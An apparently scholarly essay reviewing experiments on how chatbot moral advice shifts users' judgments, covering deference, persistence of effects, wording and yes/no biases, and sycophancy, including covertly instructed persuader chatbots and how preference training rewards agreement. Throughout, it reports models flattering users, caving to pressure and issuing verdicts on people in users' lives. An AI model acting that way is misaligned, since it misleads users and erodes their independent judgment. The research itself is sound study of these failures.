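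Wolff (2026) also found in *What Should (A)I Do?* that the effect depends on the kind of dilemma and the direction of the advice. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to respect moral rules reliably changed decisions, while advice to produce the best outcome had little effect. In everyday dilemmas, both selfish and unselfish advice worked. People who had already decided often changed their minds when the advice contradicted their decision. Across four studies, it made no meaningful difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

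Advice also influences some people more than others. Ikeda asked participants what they would have chosen without the advice. Those who generally find decisions difficult were more likely to say they would have chosen differently, whereas trust in AI made no detectable difference. People who ask a chatbot for advice are often unsure of their own view, so the averages in these experiments may understate how much it influences them.

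### Whether people defer or weigh reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes two ways advice can change a mind. One is deference. If a physicist says that matter has more than four phases, most people believe it because she seems to know what she is talking about. The other is weighing a reason. If a friend advises against an expensive mountain bike and points out that the buyer only wants to cycle five flat, paved miles to work, the buyer can see for himself that it would be a waste of money. The reason would be just as good if a stranger had mentioned it. People can also do both, giving some weight to the reason and some to the friend's opinion.

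The difference determines how much a debunking argument can weaken a belief. If the physicist turns out to be an impostor, the people who believed her no longer have grounds for their belief. But the road to work is still flat even if the friend turns out to hate cycling, so a belief based on that reason is still supported.

To find out which of these happens with chatbots, Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the United Kingdom on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

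If people follow advice because they trust the adviser, advice from someone they trust more should influence them more. The first experiment, with 189 people, used advice written by GPT-4o but attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a supposed philosopher with a doctorate. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

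In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless answers during the trial. It told one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People who had seen these answers trusted AdviceAI less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their judgments about as much as it changed the others'.

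Participants' opinion of the adviser made so little difference that they may have been weighing its reasons instead. Landes and colleagues tested this by advising another 663 people to choose the selfish option. Some read good reasons for it. Others read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The rest read absurd reasons, for example that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option, and good reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way.

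Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and give weight to the recommendation itself if the advice seems good enough and nothing is obviously wrong with it. Krügel and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Footbridge. Among participants who saw ChatGPT's recommendation without the argument, 77 percent approved of the push when the reply favoured the sacrifice and 23 percent when it opposed it. This gap was at least as large as the one with arguments. Attributing the same replies to a "moral advisor" made no significant difference.

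People may not know that they are deferring. Among participants who followed the advice and had read an argument for it, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the same advice as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice because it gets them out of a dilemma, and then find a justification for accepting it. Since they see little authority in ChatGPT, they tell themselves that its advice was plausible. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional* (2026), presents the idea about escaping a dilemma more tentatively. If this explanation is right, a user's impression that an argument convinced her is weak evidence that she weighed it.

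There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that chatbots persuade mainly through deference. First, a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The averages that Landes and colleagues report imply that good reasons moved answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. Second, the participants may already have known the reasons, since anyone reading the cases can see that $300 for the laptop is more than $200 and that five lives are at stake in Footbridge. A recommendation might work by drawing attention to the reasons on one side, which would make it more like a framing effect than like deference.

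After advice to be selfish, the average answer in the groups given good reasons or no reasons fell from 25 to 17 points above the midpoint, which is still on the unselfish side of the scale. So the chatbot was probably not the main basis for most of these people's verdicts, though a minority may have changed sides.

### What remains after two weeks

Two research groups had participants talk with a language model instead of reading a single paragraph of advice, and tested them again later. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, instructing one to follow deontological principles and the other to follow utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being. They measured how far each chatbot moved people toward the theory it followed.

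One verdict on a case like Footbridge cannot show which theory a person leans toward. Someone who approves of the push may care strongly about saving lives, or may just have little objection to killing. Process dissociation, a method from the psychologists Conway and Gawronski, separates these tendencies with two sets of ten dilemmas. In one set, a harmful act produces a greater good, so the theories conflict. In the other, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so the act is wrong under both theories.

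The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's verdict with probability *U*. When it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm decides with probability *D*, and if neither does, she accepts the act. This gives two equations:

share of acts rejected when the harm is not worth it = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

share of acts rejected when the harm serves a greater good = (1 − *U*) × *D*

The utilitarian inclination, *U*, is the first share minus the second. The deontological inclination, *D*, is the second share divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects eight of ten acts in the first case and four of ten in the second has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.67.

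In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time without a chatbot. The table gives standardized average scores, where 0 is the average over the whole experiment and 1 is about one standard deviation above that.

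| Inclination and chatbot | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination that matched its instructions by more than 0.8 and did not significantly change the other. Two weeks later, about 72 percent of the deontological shift and 81 percent of the utilitarian shift remained. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but comparing the two groups helps rule out some other explanations. Practice with the dilemmas, for example, would probably have affected both groups alike, so it cannot easily explain why they moved in different directions.

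Lyu and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends to questions the chatbot never discussed. They assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty, on seven-point scales. Both chatbots again shifted moral inclinations compared with no chatbot. According to their analysis, the rise in deontological inclination lowered agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect on agreement was about half a point, for abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected people with stronger deontological inclinations to avoid endorsing a change that might violate a moral value.

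The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas. The analysis estimates how much the chatbot raised deontological scores and multiplies this by how strongly those scores were associated with opposition to a policy. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, not the scores. A religious upbringing, for example, might make someone both more averse to causing harm and more opposed to abortion, even if neither attitude causes the other. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings directly would avoid this problem, but Lyu and colleagues base their conclusion on these indirect effects.

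In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about harmless topics such as cats and dogs. In the other four, the chatbot discussed the act and followed hidden instructions to try to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5.

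Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating for discussed acts that they had first rated above 5 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had rated any discussed acts below 5, and the average for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The average for acts they had not discussed stayed near 5.5 throughout. Teng and colleagues conclude that the conversations had a lasting effect, which may have grown.

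However, the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. An extreme rating is partly due to chance, so a second rating of the same act will usually be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. The main comparison does not show this effect in the undiscussed acts because they include both high and low ratings. If the high ones fall and the low ones rise, the average hardly changes.

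In their supplement, Teng and colleagues address this by splitting the undiscussed acts into those with high and low first ratings. Ratings in neither group changed significantly within the session, while ratings of the discussed acts did, so the immediate effect is probably real. But by the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed acts that had started high had fallen significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts had held steady. The gap between discussed and undiscussed acts therefore narrowed during the two weeks, although the researchers take this result as evidence that persuasion lasted. To show that an effect remained, they would have to compare the total change since the first rating in both groups, but they report only the change after the conversation. The experiment supports a short-term effect much better than a lasting one.

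Even the short-term effect may not be entirely due to persuasion. Thinking about an act for five minutes might make people's views of it less extreme without any pressure from a chatbot, and the conversations about cats and dogs didn't give them a chance to do that thinking.

In both experiments, the direction of the influence did not depend on the merits of the case. Lyu and colleagues assigned the moral theory at random. Teng and colleagues' chatbot would have argued for leniency with a person who rated an act 7, and for severity with a person who rated the same act 3. Its arguments could still be good, since it was instructed to bring up pressures on the wrongdoer when arguing for leniency and foreseeable harm when arguing for severity, and both can be relevant. But even a participant who weighed the arguments carefully would have been weighing a selection that depended on her own first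 answer.

### Changed intuitions or changed answers

A participant may change her answer without believing the new one, to please the experimenter or avoid an argument. Retesting her later without the chatbot removes some of this pressure. Lyu and colleagues infer from the lasting shifts that participants had internalized the chatbot's arguments and were not merely complying.

Their result makes mere compliance less likely but does not show that intuitions changed. A participant might have remembered her earlier answers, since the final test used the same 20 dilemmas. She might have learned a rule, such as never using a person merely as a means, and applied it step by step. Or the acts might have come to seem wrong to her without inference, and only this would be a new moral intuition. With new dilemmas at the follow-up, participants could not have relied on remembered answers. Asking for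 quick verdicts would have made it harder to apply a rule deliberately. The policy questions were new, but participants answered them in the same session as the conversations.

Teng and colleagues' participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The lenient conversations had no significant effect on those ratings, though one might expect people to want less punishment for an act that had come to seem much less wrong. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions targeted immorality and that punishment is a separate judgment. Another possible explanation is that some participants changed their immorality ratings more than their views.

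A debunking argument does not require a change in intuition, but a changed intuition would be harder to correct than a single belief. Ana can discount her belief that she did nothing wrong as long as she remembers that a chatbot told her so. If many such conversations made tactless acts seem harmless to her, she might forget where that impression came from and use it to judge other people. Greene's account of intuitions as products of learning makes this plausible, since conversations with a chatbot could be part of that learning. Testing this would require following people for much longer than two weeks.

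### What models do without instructions to persuade

Most of these experiments test language models that were instructed to take a side. Lyu and colleagues gave each chatbot a moral theory, Teng and colleagues gave theirs a target, and Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write a case for each option. Krügel and colleagues used replies that ChatGPT gave without such instructions, but they picked two that gave clear advice. They report that ChatGPT later recognized the trolley dilemma and stopped recommending either option. A model that presents both sides might change people's moral judgments less, or shift different people's judgments in opposite directions.

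Models can also influence people without being instructed to persuade, for example through biased suggestions from writing assistants or through sycophancy, which one Stanford researcher considers a safety issue (Stanford University, 2026). People also act on what ordinary models tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed personal matters such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later reported following its advice. But people can follow advice because it matches what they already wanted to do, and the trial measured behaviour, not moral belief.

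In the largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, or that the user was handing over value judgments or decisions to Claude. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were substantially more common for topics such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude declared people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about them, without asking about the user's values.

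The conversations show that some users ask for moral verdicts and receive them, but they usually don't show what those users believed before or afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for harm. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so training on such ratings could reinforce the model behaviour that creates this potential.

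## Advice that changes with the wording of the question

If rewording a question changes a chatbot's answer, and people adopt the answer they get, then their beliefs depend partly on how they happened to word the question. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about framing would then apply to those beliefs. Most researchers have studied only one of these two effects, but Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied both in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*.

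### From a reworded question to a changed belief

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it questions such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five ...", varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each.

A week later, they recruited 1,851 people in the United States. Each participant read one of the six answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and then judged either Switch or Footbridge. People's judgments followed the advice in both dilemmas, whichever source they saw. In Footbridge, most people approved of pushing the man after reading an answer in favour of the sacrifice, and most disapproved after reading an answer against it.

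When participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, its effect was 5.4 times its standard error in Footbridge and 3.8 times in Switch. If each group had about 96 people, these figures correspond to gaps of very roughly 40 and 27 percentage points. The first estimate is close to the 43 points the same researchers later found in Footbridge with two of these answers.

However, the results cover only 767 participants, or 41 percent of the sample. After the judgments, Krügel and colleagues asked participants to identify their adviser and recall the advice, and analysed only those who got both right. They had registered this rule in advance, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results, but it may still have exaggerated the effect. People who ignored the advice were probably less likely to remember it. Others may have approved of the push despite being advised against it, then misremembered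 the advice as favourable, and the rule would have excluded them too. If the advice had no effect on the excluded participants, a gap of 40 points would shrink to about 16 in the full sample.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. They could all have been right. If half of each group would have approved without advice, and the advice moved 20 percent of each group in opposite directions, the gap between the groups would be 40 points, yet 80 percent would have kept the same verdict. Better evidence that participants misjudged the effect is that the judgments they said they would have made without the advice still differed according to the advice they got. If they had known how it affected them, those judgments should have been about the same in both groups. Participants also seemed to think other people were easier to influence, since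 only 67 percent said the others would have made the same judgment without the advice.

The experiment cannot show how often wording decides ChatGPT's answer, because the researchers deliberately kept equal numbers of answers on each side. It also doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of chance. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the answers as varying randomly as the researchers rephrased the question and kept asking. The distinction between wording and chance hardly matters for the debunking argument, since both are irrelevant to the morality of the sacrifice.

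### Yes, no and the names of the options

Plain rewording now seems to change verdicts much less often. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral cases in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine cases, with or without extra reasoning before the answer. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, but a model that changed its verdict half the time would have about a 1 percent chance of being this consistent.

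Models may also be steadier on famous cases than on new ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports tests with many variants of a published scenario in which a model can engage in insider trading. Rewording strongly affected what four of the models did. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in 27,000 trials with altered versions. These three may reject insider trading however someone presents it, or they may have learned in training to recognize this scenario. If they only recognized it, the result is weak evidence about how they handle dilemmas from users' own lives.

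The answer format can affect a model's moral judgements more than the wording of the story. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences, such as sparing the old over the young, almost entirely reversed.

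In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested larger models and found that most leaned toward answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. The 474 people who answered the same dilemmas did not lean toward "no". The researchers found the same difference in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The models in their first study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

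Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models and separated several causes of this inconsistency. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes it may favour the word "no", or whichever option the prompt lists last. Let *d* be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when "yes" expresses endorsement, minus the probability when "no" does. A consistent model has a *d* of zero. Measuring *d* with each option listed first gives the two effects:

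effect of the word = (*d* with "yes" first + *d* with "no" first) / 2

effect of the position = (*d* with "yes" first − *d* with "no" first) / 2

With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extra reasoning was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action if it had to answer "yes" to do so (*d* = −0.91). The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly consistent (*d* = −0.08), but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, whichever course of action that verdict endorsed. Every model showed some effect of this kind, and the newest, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not the most consistent.

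These effects may be smaller in ordinary conversation. They nearly vanished on dilemmas where a model clearly favoured one side. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5 percent of the responses committed to one course of action, and these decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options. Most chatbot advice is also free text, but many users, like Ana, ask yes-or-no questions, which Huang's free-text prompts did not include.

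Cheung and colleagues also found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. In one version, a friend who can put the deer down is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must answer whether the driver should tell him to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model must answer whether the driver should stop him. If the model answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

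Lee and colleagues selected 218 such scenarios because models playing different schools of ethics disagreed about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in 17.9 percent of these scenarios, and Grok 4.3 in 11.9 percent. In a random sample from the full set, the rates were 8.3 and 5.1 percent. The larger model had the lower rate in each of the three model families where the researchers compared two sizes.

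Preferring inaction is less clearly a defect than preferring the word "no", because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who thinks the driver should neither order a killing nor interfere with a friend's act of mercy could answer "no" twice without contradiction.

### When a new wording carries moral information

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires the facts to stay the same while the words change. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026), GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 percent of the time when asked whether sacrificing one person was "morally permissible", but it often refused to answer when the question began "Should I". This example may not meet the requirement. An act can be permissible without being what one should do, so different answers to the two questions need not conflict.

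It is harder to say whether a change of narrator carries moral information. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote the posts, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

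| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three repeats) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Added remarks that might sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits had about as much effect as asking again. This is slightly generous to the models, because the 8.3 percent includes every post on which any of the three repeats differed, which gives chance more opportunities than a single edited version does. For GPT-4.1, the edits changed 7.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 3.9 percent for the repeats.

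The retellings had a much larger effect. A model could have a good reason to treat first-person and third-person accounts of the same events differently, because a first-person narrator has a stake in the verdict and may have left things out, while a third-person account looks more like a neutral summary. But a user who rewrites her own story in the third person knows that it is still her side. If the verdict changes, she has learned nothing new about what she did, and she has reason to doubt both answers.

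Some of the added remarks were plainly evidence, such as a narrator's admission that he had reacted the same way before, which reveals a pattern. But the remark that he didn't think he had done anything wrong revealed little beyond his opinion, and adding it raised the share of verdicts that blamed him alone by 1.9 percentage points.

Changing the instructions adds no moral information, yet asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. This test used only 100 posts, chosen to include equal numbers of each type of verdict. The figure would probably be lower for typical posts, because verdicts that blame only the other party are by far the most stable and make up more than half of the full set.

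An adviser should respond to some changes in a question, and one that never changed its verdict would fail the insensitivity test. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, altered dilemmas in ways known to move human judgment, such as making the people in danger relatives instead of strangers. Most of their 22 models became 5 to 15 points more likely to favour breaking a moral rule, and 132 people shifted by about 8 to 12 points. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones. If family ties and the other added details matter morally, some of the apparent progress in consistency may come from models responding less to relevant details. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests separately whether a verdict survives reordering the options and whether it withstands the user's premises.

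### Training and the effect on users

Preference training has no obvious way to correct this kind of inconsistency. A rater compares two answers to the same question and doesn't see how the model would have answered a different wording. Contradictory answers to two wordings can each win their comparisons if both are well written.

Cheung and colleagues found evidence that training for chatbot use causes the biases toward "no" and toward inaction. Dolan reports that they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the version trained only on text and one that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments showed neither. The comparison covers one family of models and doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of the training on sample conversations that usually comes before it. Maier, one of Cheung's colleagues,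 told Dolan that relying on people's ratings of answers is "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases", and recommended testing for inconsistency directly.

Instructions can make the answers more consistent, but not reliably. Lee and colleagues asked eight models to reason step by step before answering, which cut the average rate of answering "no" to both versions from 30 to 14 percent. Some of those answers became "yes" to both, which is no more consistent. Asking the models to imagine the reversed situation raised the rate to 57 percent.

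The evidence is thinnest on the size test. Maier said that his group had not studied how users react to the biased advice. Krügel and colleagues measured users' judgments, but they deliberately used contradictory answers from 2022. Newer models seem to contradict themselves less often when only a question's wording changes, so the same experiment today would probably find that wording affects fewer people's beliefs, even if people follow advice just as readily.

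### Whether a human adviser would do better

Framing effects also change some human advisers' verdicts. People were less affected by the yes–no bias than the models that Cheung and colleagues tested. Recent models may be as consistent as most people when a question is simply reworded, but none of these studies gave people and models the same reworded cases.

But even if people are no better, that affects only which adviser to choose, not how reliable the chatbot's verdict is. If a friend would also have given the opposite verdict had Ana worded the question differently, she has the same reason to doubt the friend.

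It also matters whether the errors are random. When friends make independent mistakes, asking more of them helps because the mistakes tend to cancel out. A model biased toward answering "no" will keep that bias however often Ana repeats her question. To notice it, she would have to reverse the question, asking both whether she wronged her friend and whether she treated her friend fairly.

It is easier to check whether wording affects a chatbot's advice than a friend's. A friend remembers the first question and may stick to the first answer, whereas a chatbot without access to earlier conversations can start afresh in a new one. This makes Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation easier to meet, at least for doubts about wording. Repeating the same question is also informative, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were about twice as likely to flip on posts where a model's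 repeated answers varied widely as on posts where they hardly varied. The participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment each saw only one answer, so they had no such warning.

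## Sycophantic agreement with the user

A user's wording often shows which answer she hopes for, and a sycophantic model is biased toward that answer. Unlike a bias toward the word "no", sycophancy pushes different users in different directions, usually the way each was already leaning. A user may have believed the sycophantic answer before she asked, so the chatbot may only have made her more confident in it.

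### Agreement with claims and with conduct

Researchers first measured sycophancy as agreement with claims. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said she liked it. They often repeated her mistake when she credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked. They also sometimes gave up a correct answer when she said she didn't think it was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

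People who ask for moral advice usually want a judgment of what they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a model's general affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it rejects her claim but affirms her conduct. A test that counts only agreement with stated claims would miss this kind of sycophancy.

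Neither kind of agreement is always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires a judgment about who is right, which is easy to make in questions about poets but hard in quarrels between friends.

### How training can reward agreement

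The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the people who rate models' answers. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would pick an answer, other things being equal. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters were also more likely to pick truthful answers.

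The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on such choices, scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

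Training against the reward model can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this works in an idealized case. Training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user and half correct her, and that raters pick the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time. On the formula that links scores to choices, agreeing answers then lead by about 0.24 points. If all answers of each kind score the same, then after training

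share of answers that agree = *e*^(0.24*β*) / (1 + *e*^(0.24*β*)).

This gives 56 percent when *β* is 1, 77 percent when it is 5 and 92 percent when it is 10. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistaken user to begin with. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time, a *β* of 5 would raise this to about 3 percent.

Preference training has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's preference training, but the model was already sycophantic when that training began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in social sycophancy came from the earlier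 training on sample conversations, which raised the models' scores from 41–53 percent to 75–84 percent. The people who write or choose those conversations may therefore have more influence than the raters.

Under the correction test, it still matters whether raters penalize unwarranted moral agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human ratings. For cases where the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, they compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer and how often the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points. It led by 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. So some feedback strongly rewards unwarranted moral agreement and some very slightly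 discourages it, depending partly on who the raters are.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. They used another language model to classify whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

| What users described | Items | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models |
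|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Conflicts in which a Reddit forum blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | no baseline | 47% |

The 87 percent is inferred from Cheng and colleagues' report that models affirmed advice seekers "48% more than humans". They apparently mean 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39 percent, since their chart gives each model's difference from that rate. The second row shows zero because they took only posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong, although individual readers may have affirmed some of them.

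Figures from ordinary use are much lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. This is consistent with the 51 percent, because the forum had blamed every poster in that sample, whereas many of Claude's users were presumably in the right, and agreeing with them is not sycophantic. The rate of sycophancy was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude and 9 percent when they did not.

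Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models. In a test built from conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

Most researchers test models through the programming interfaces that developers use, not the websites where most people talk to chatbots. Klem and Peters (2026) tested four models both ways in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. On four measures of social sycophancy combined, ChatGPT-5.3 scored 82 percent on its website and 64 percent through the programming interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64 and 45 percent) and Gemini 3 Flash (57 and 47 percent) were also more sycophantic on their websites, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less so (61 and 68 percent).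 Studies such as Cheng and colleagues' may therefore understate the sycophancy many users encounter. *SyPS* (2026) gives another reason to suspect this: researchers often test neutral wording, but real users express confidence, distress or a wish for validation, and these cues affect how models respond.

One of Klem and Peters's four measures uses pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A model counts as sycophantic if it clears the narrator of each post. DeepSeek did this in 43 percent of pairs on its website and 82 percent through its programming interface. ChatGPT did it 24 percentage points more often on its website than through its interface. The measure is an irrelevance test, because who is asking has no bearing on who was at fault.

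Yielding to a user is sometimes correct, because the user may know better. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) therefore compared pressure towards right answers with pressure towards wrong ones. They gave nine models questions with two possible answers, and added remarks that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, strong remarks corrected 40 percent of the models' wrong answers and reversed 32 percent of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent, so the models yielded equally often to both kinds of pressure.

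This result is less clearly a failure of the insensitivity test than it seems, because the models answered only 50.3 percent of the moral questions correctly before any pressure, no better than guessing. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has no basis for resisting only the bad pressure. The result may reflect how these models handle this set of questions more than their moral judgment in general. The experiment also used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the pressure came from the reported views of experts and majorities instead of the user's own opinion.

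### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In each, the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their imagined behavior, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds.

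The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after affirmation than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI (801) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

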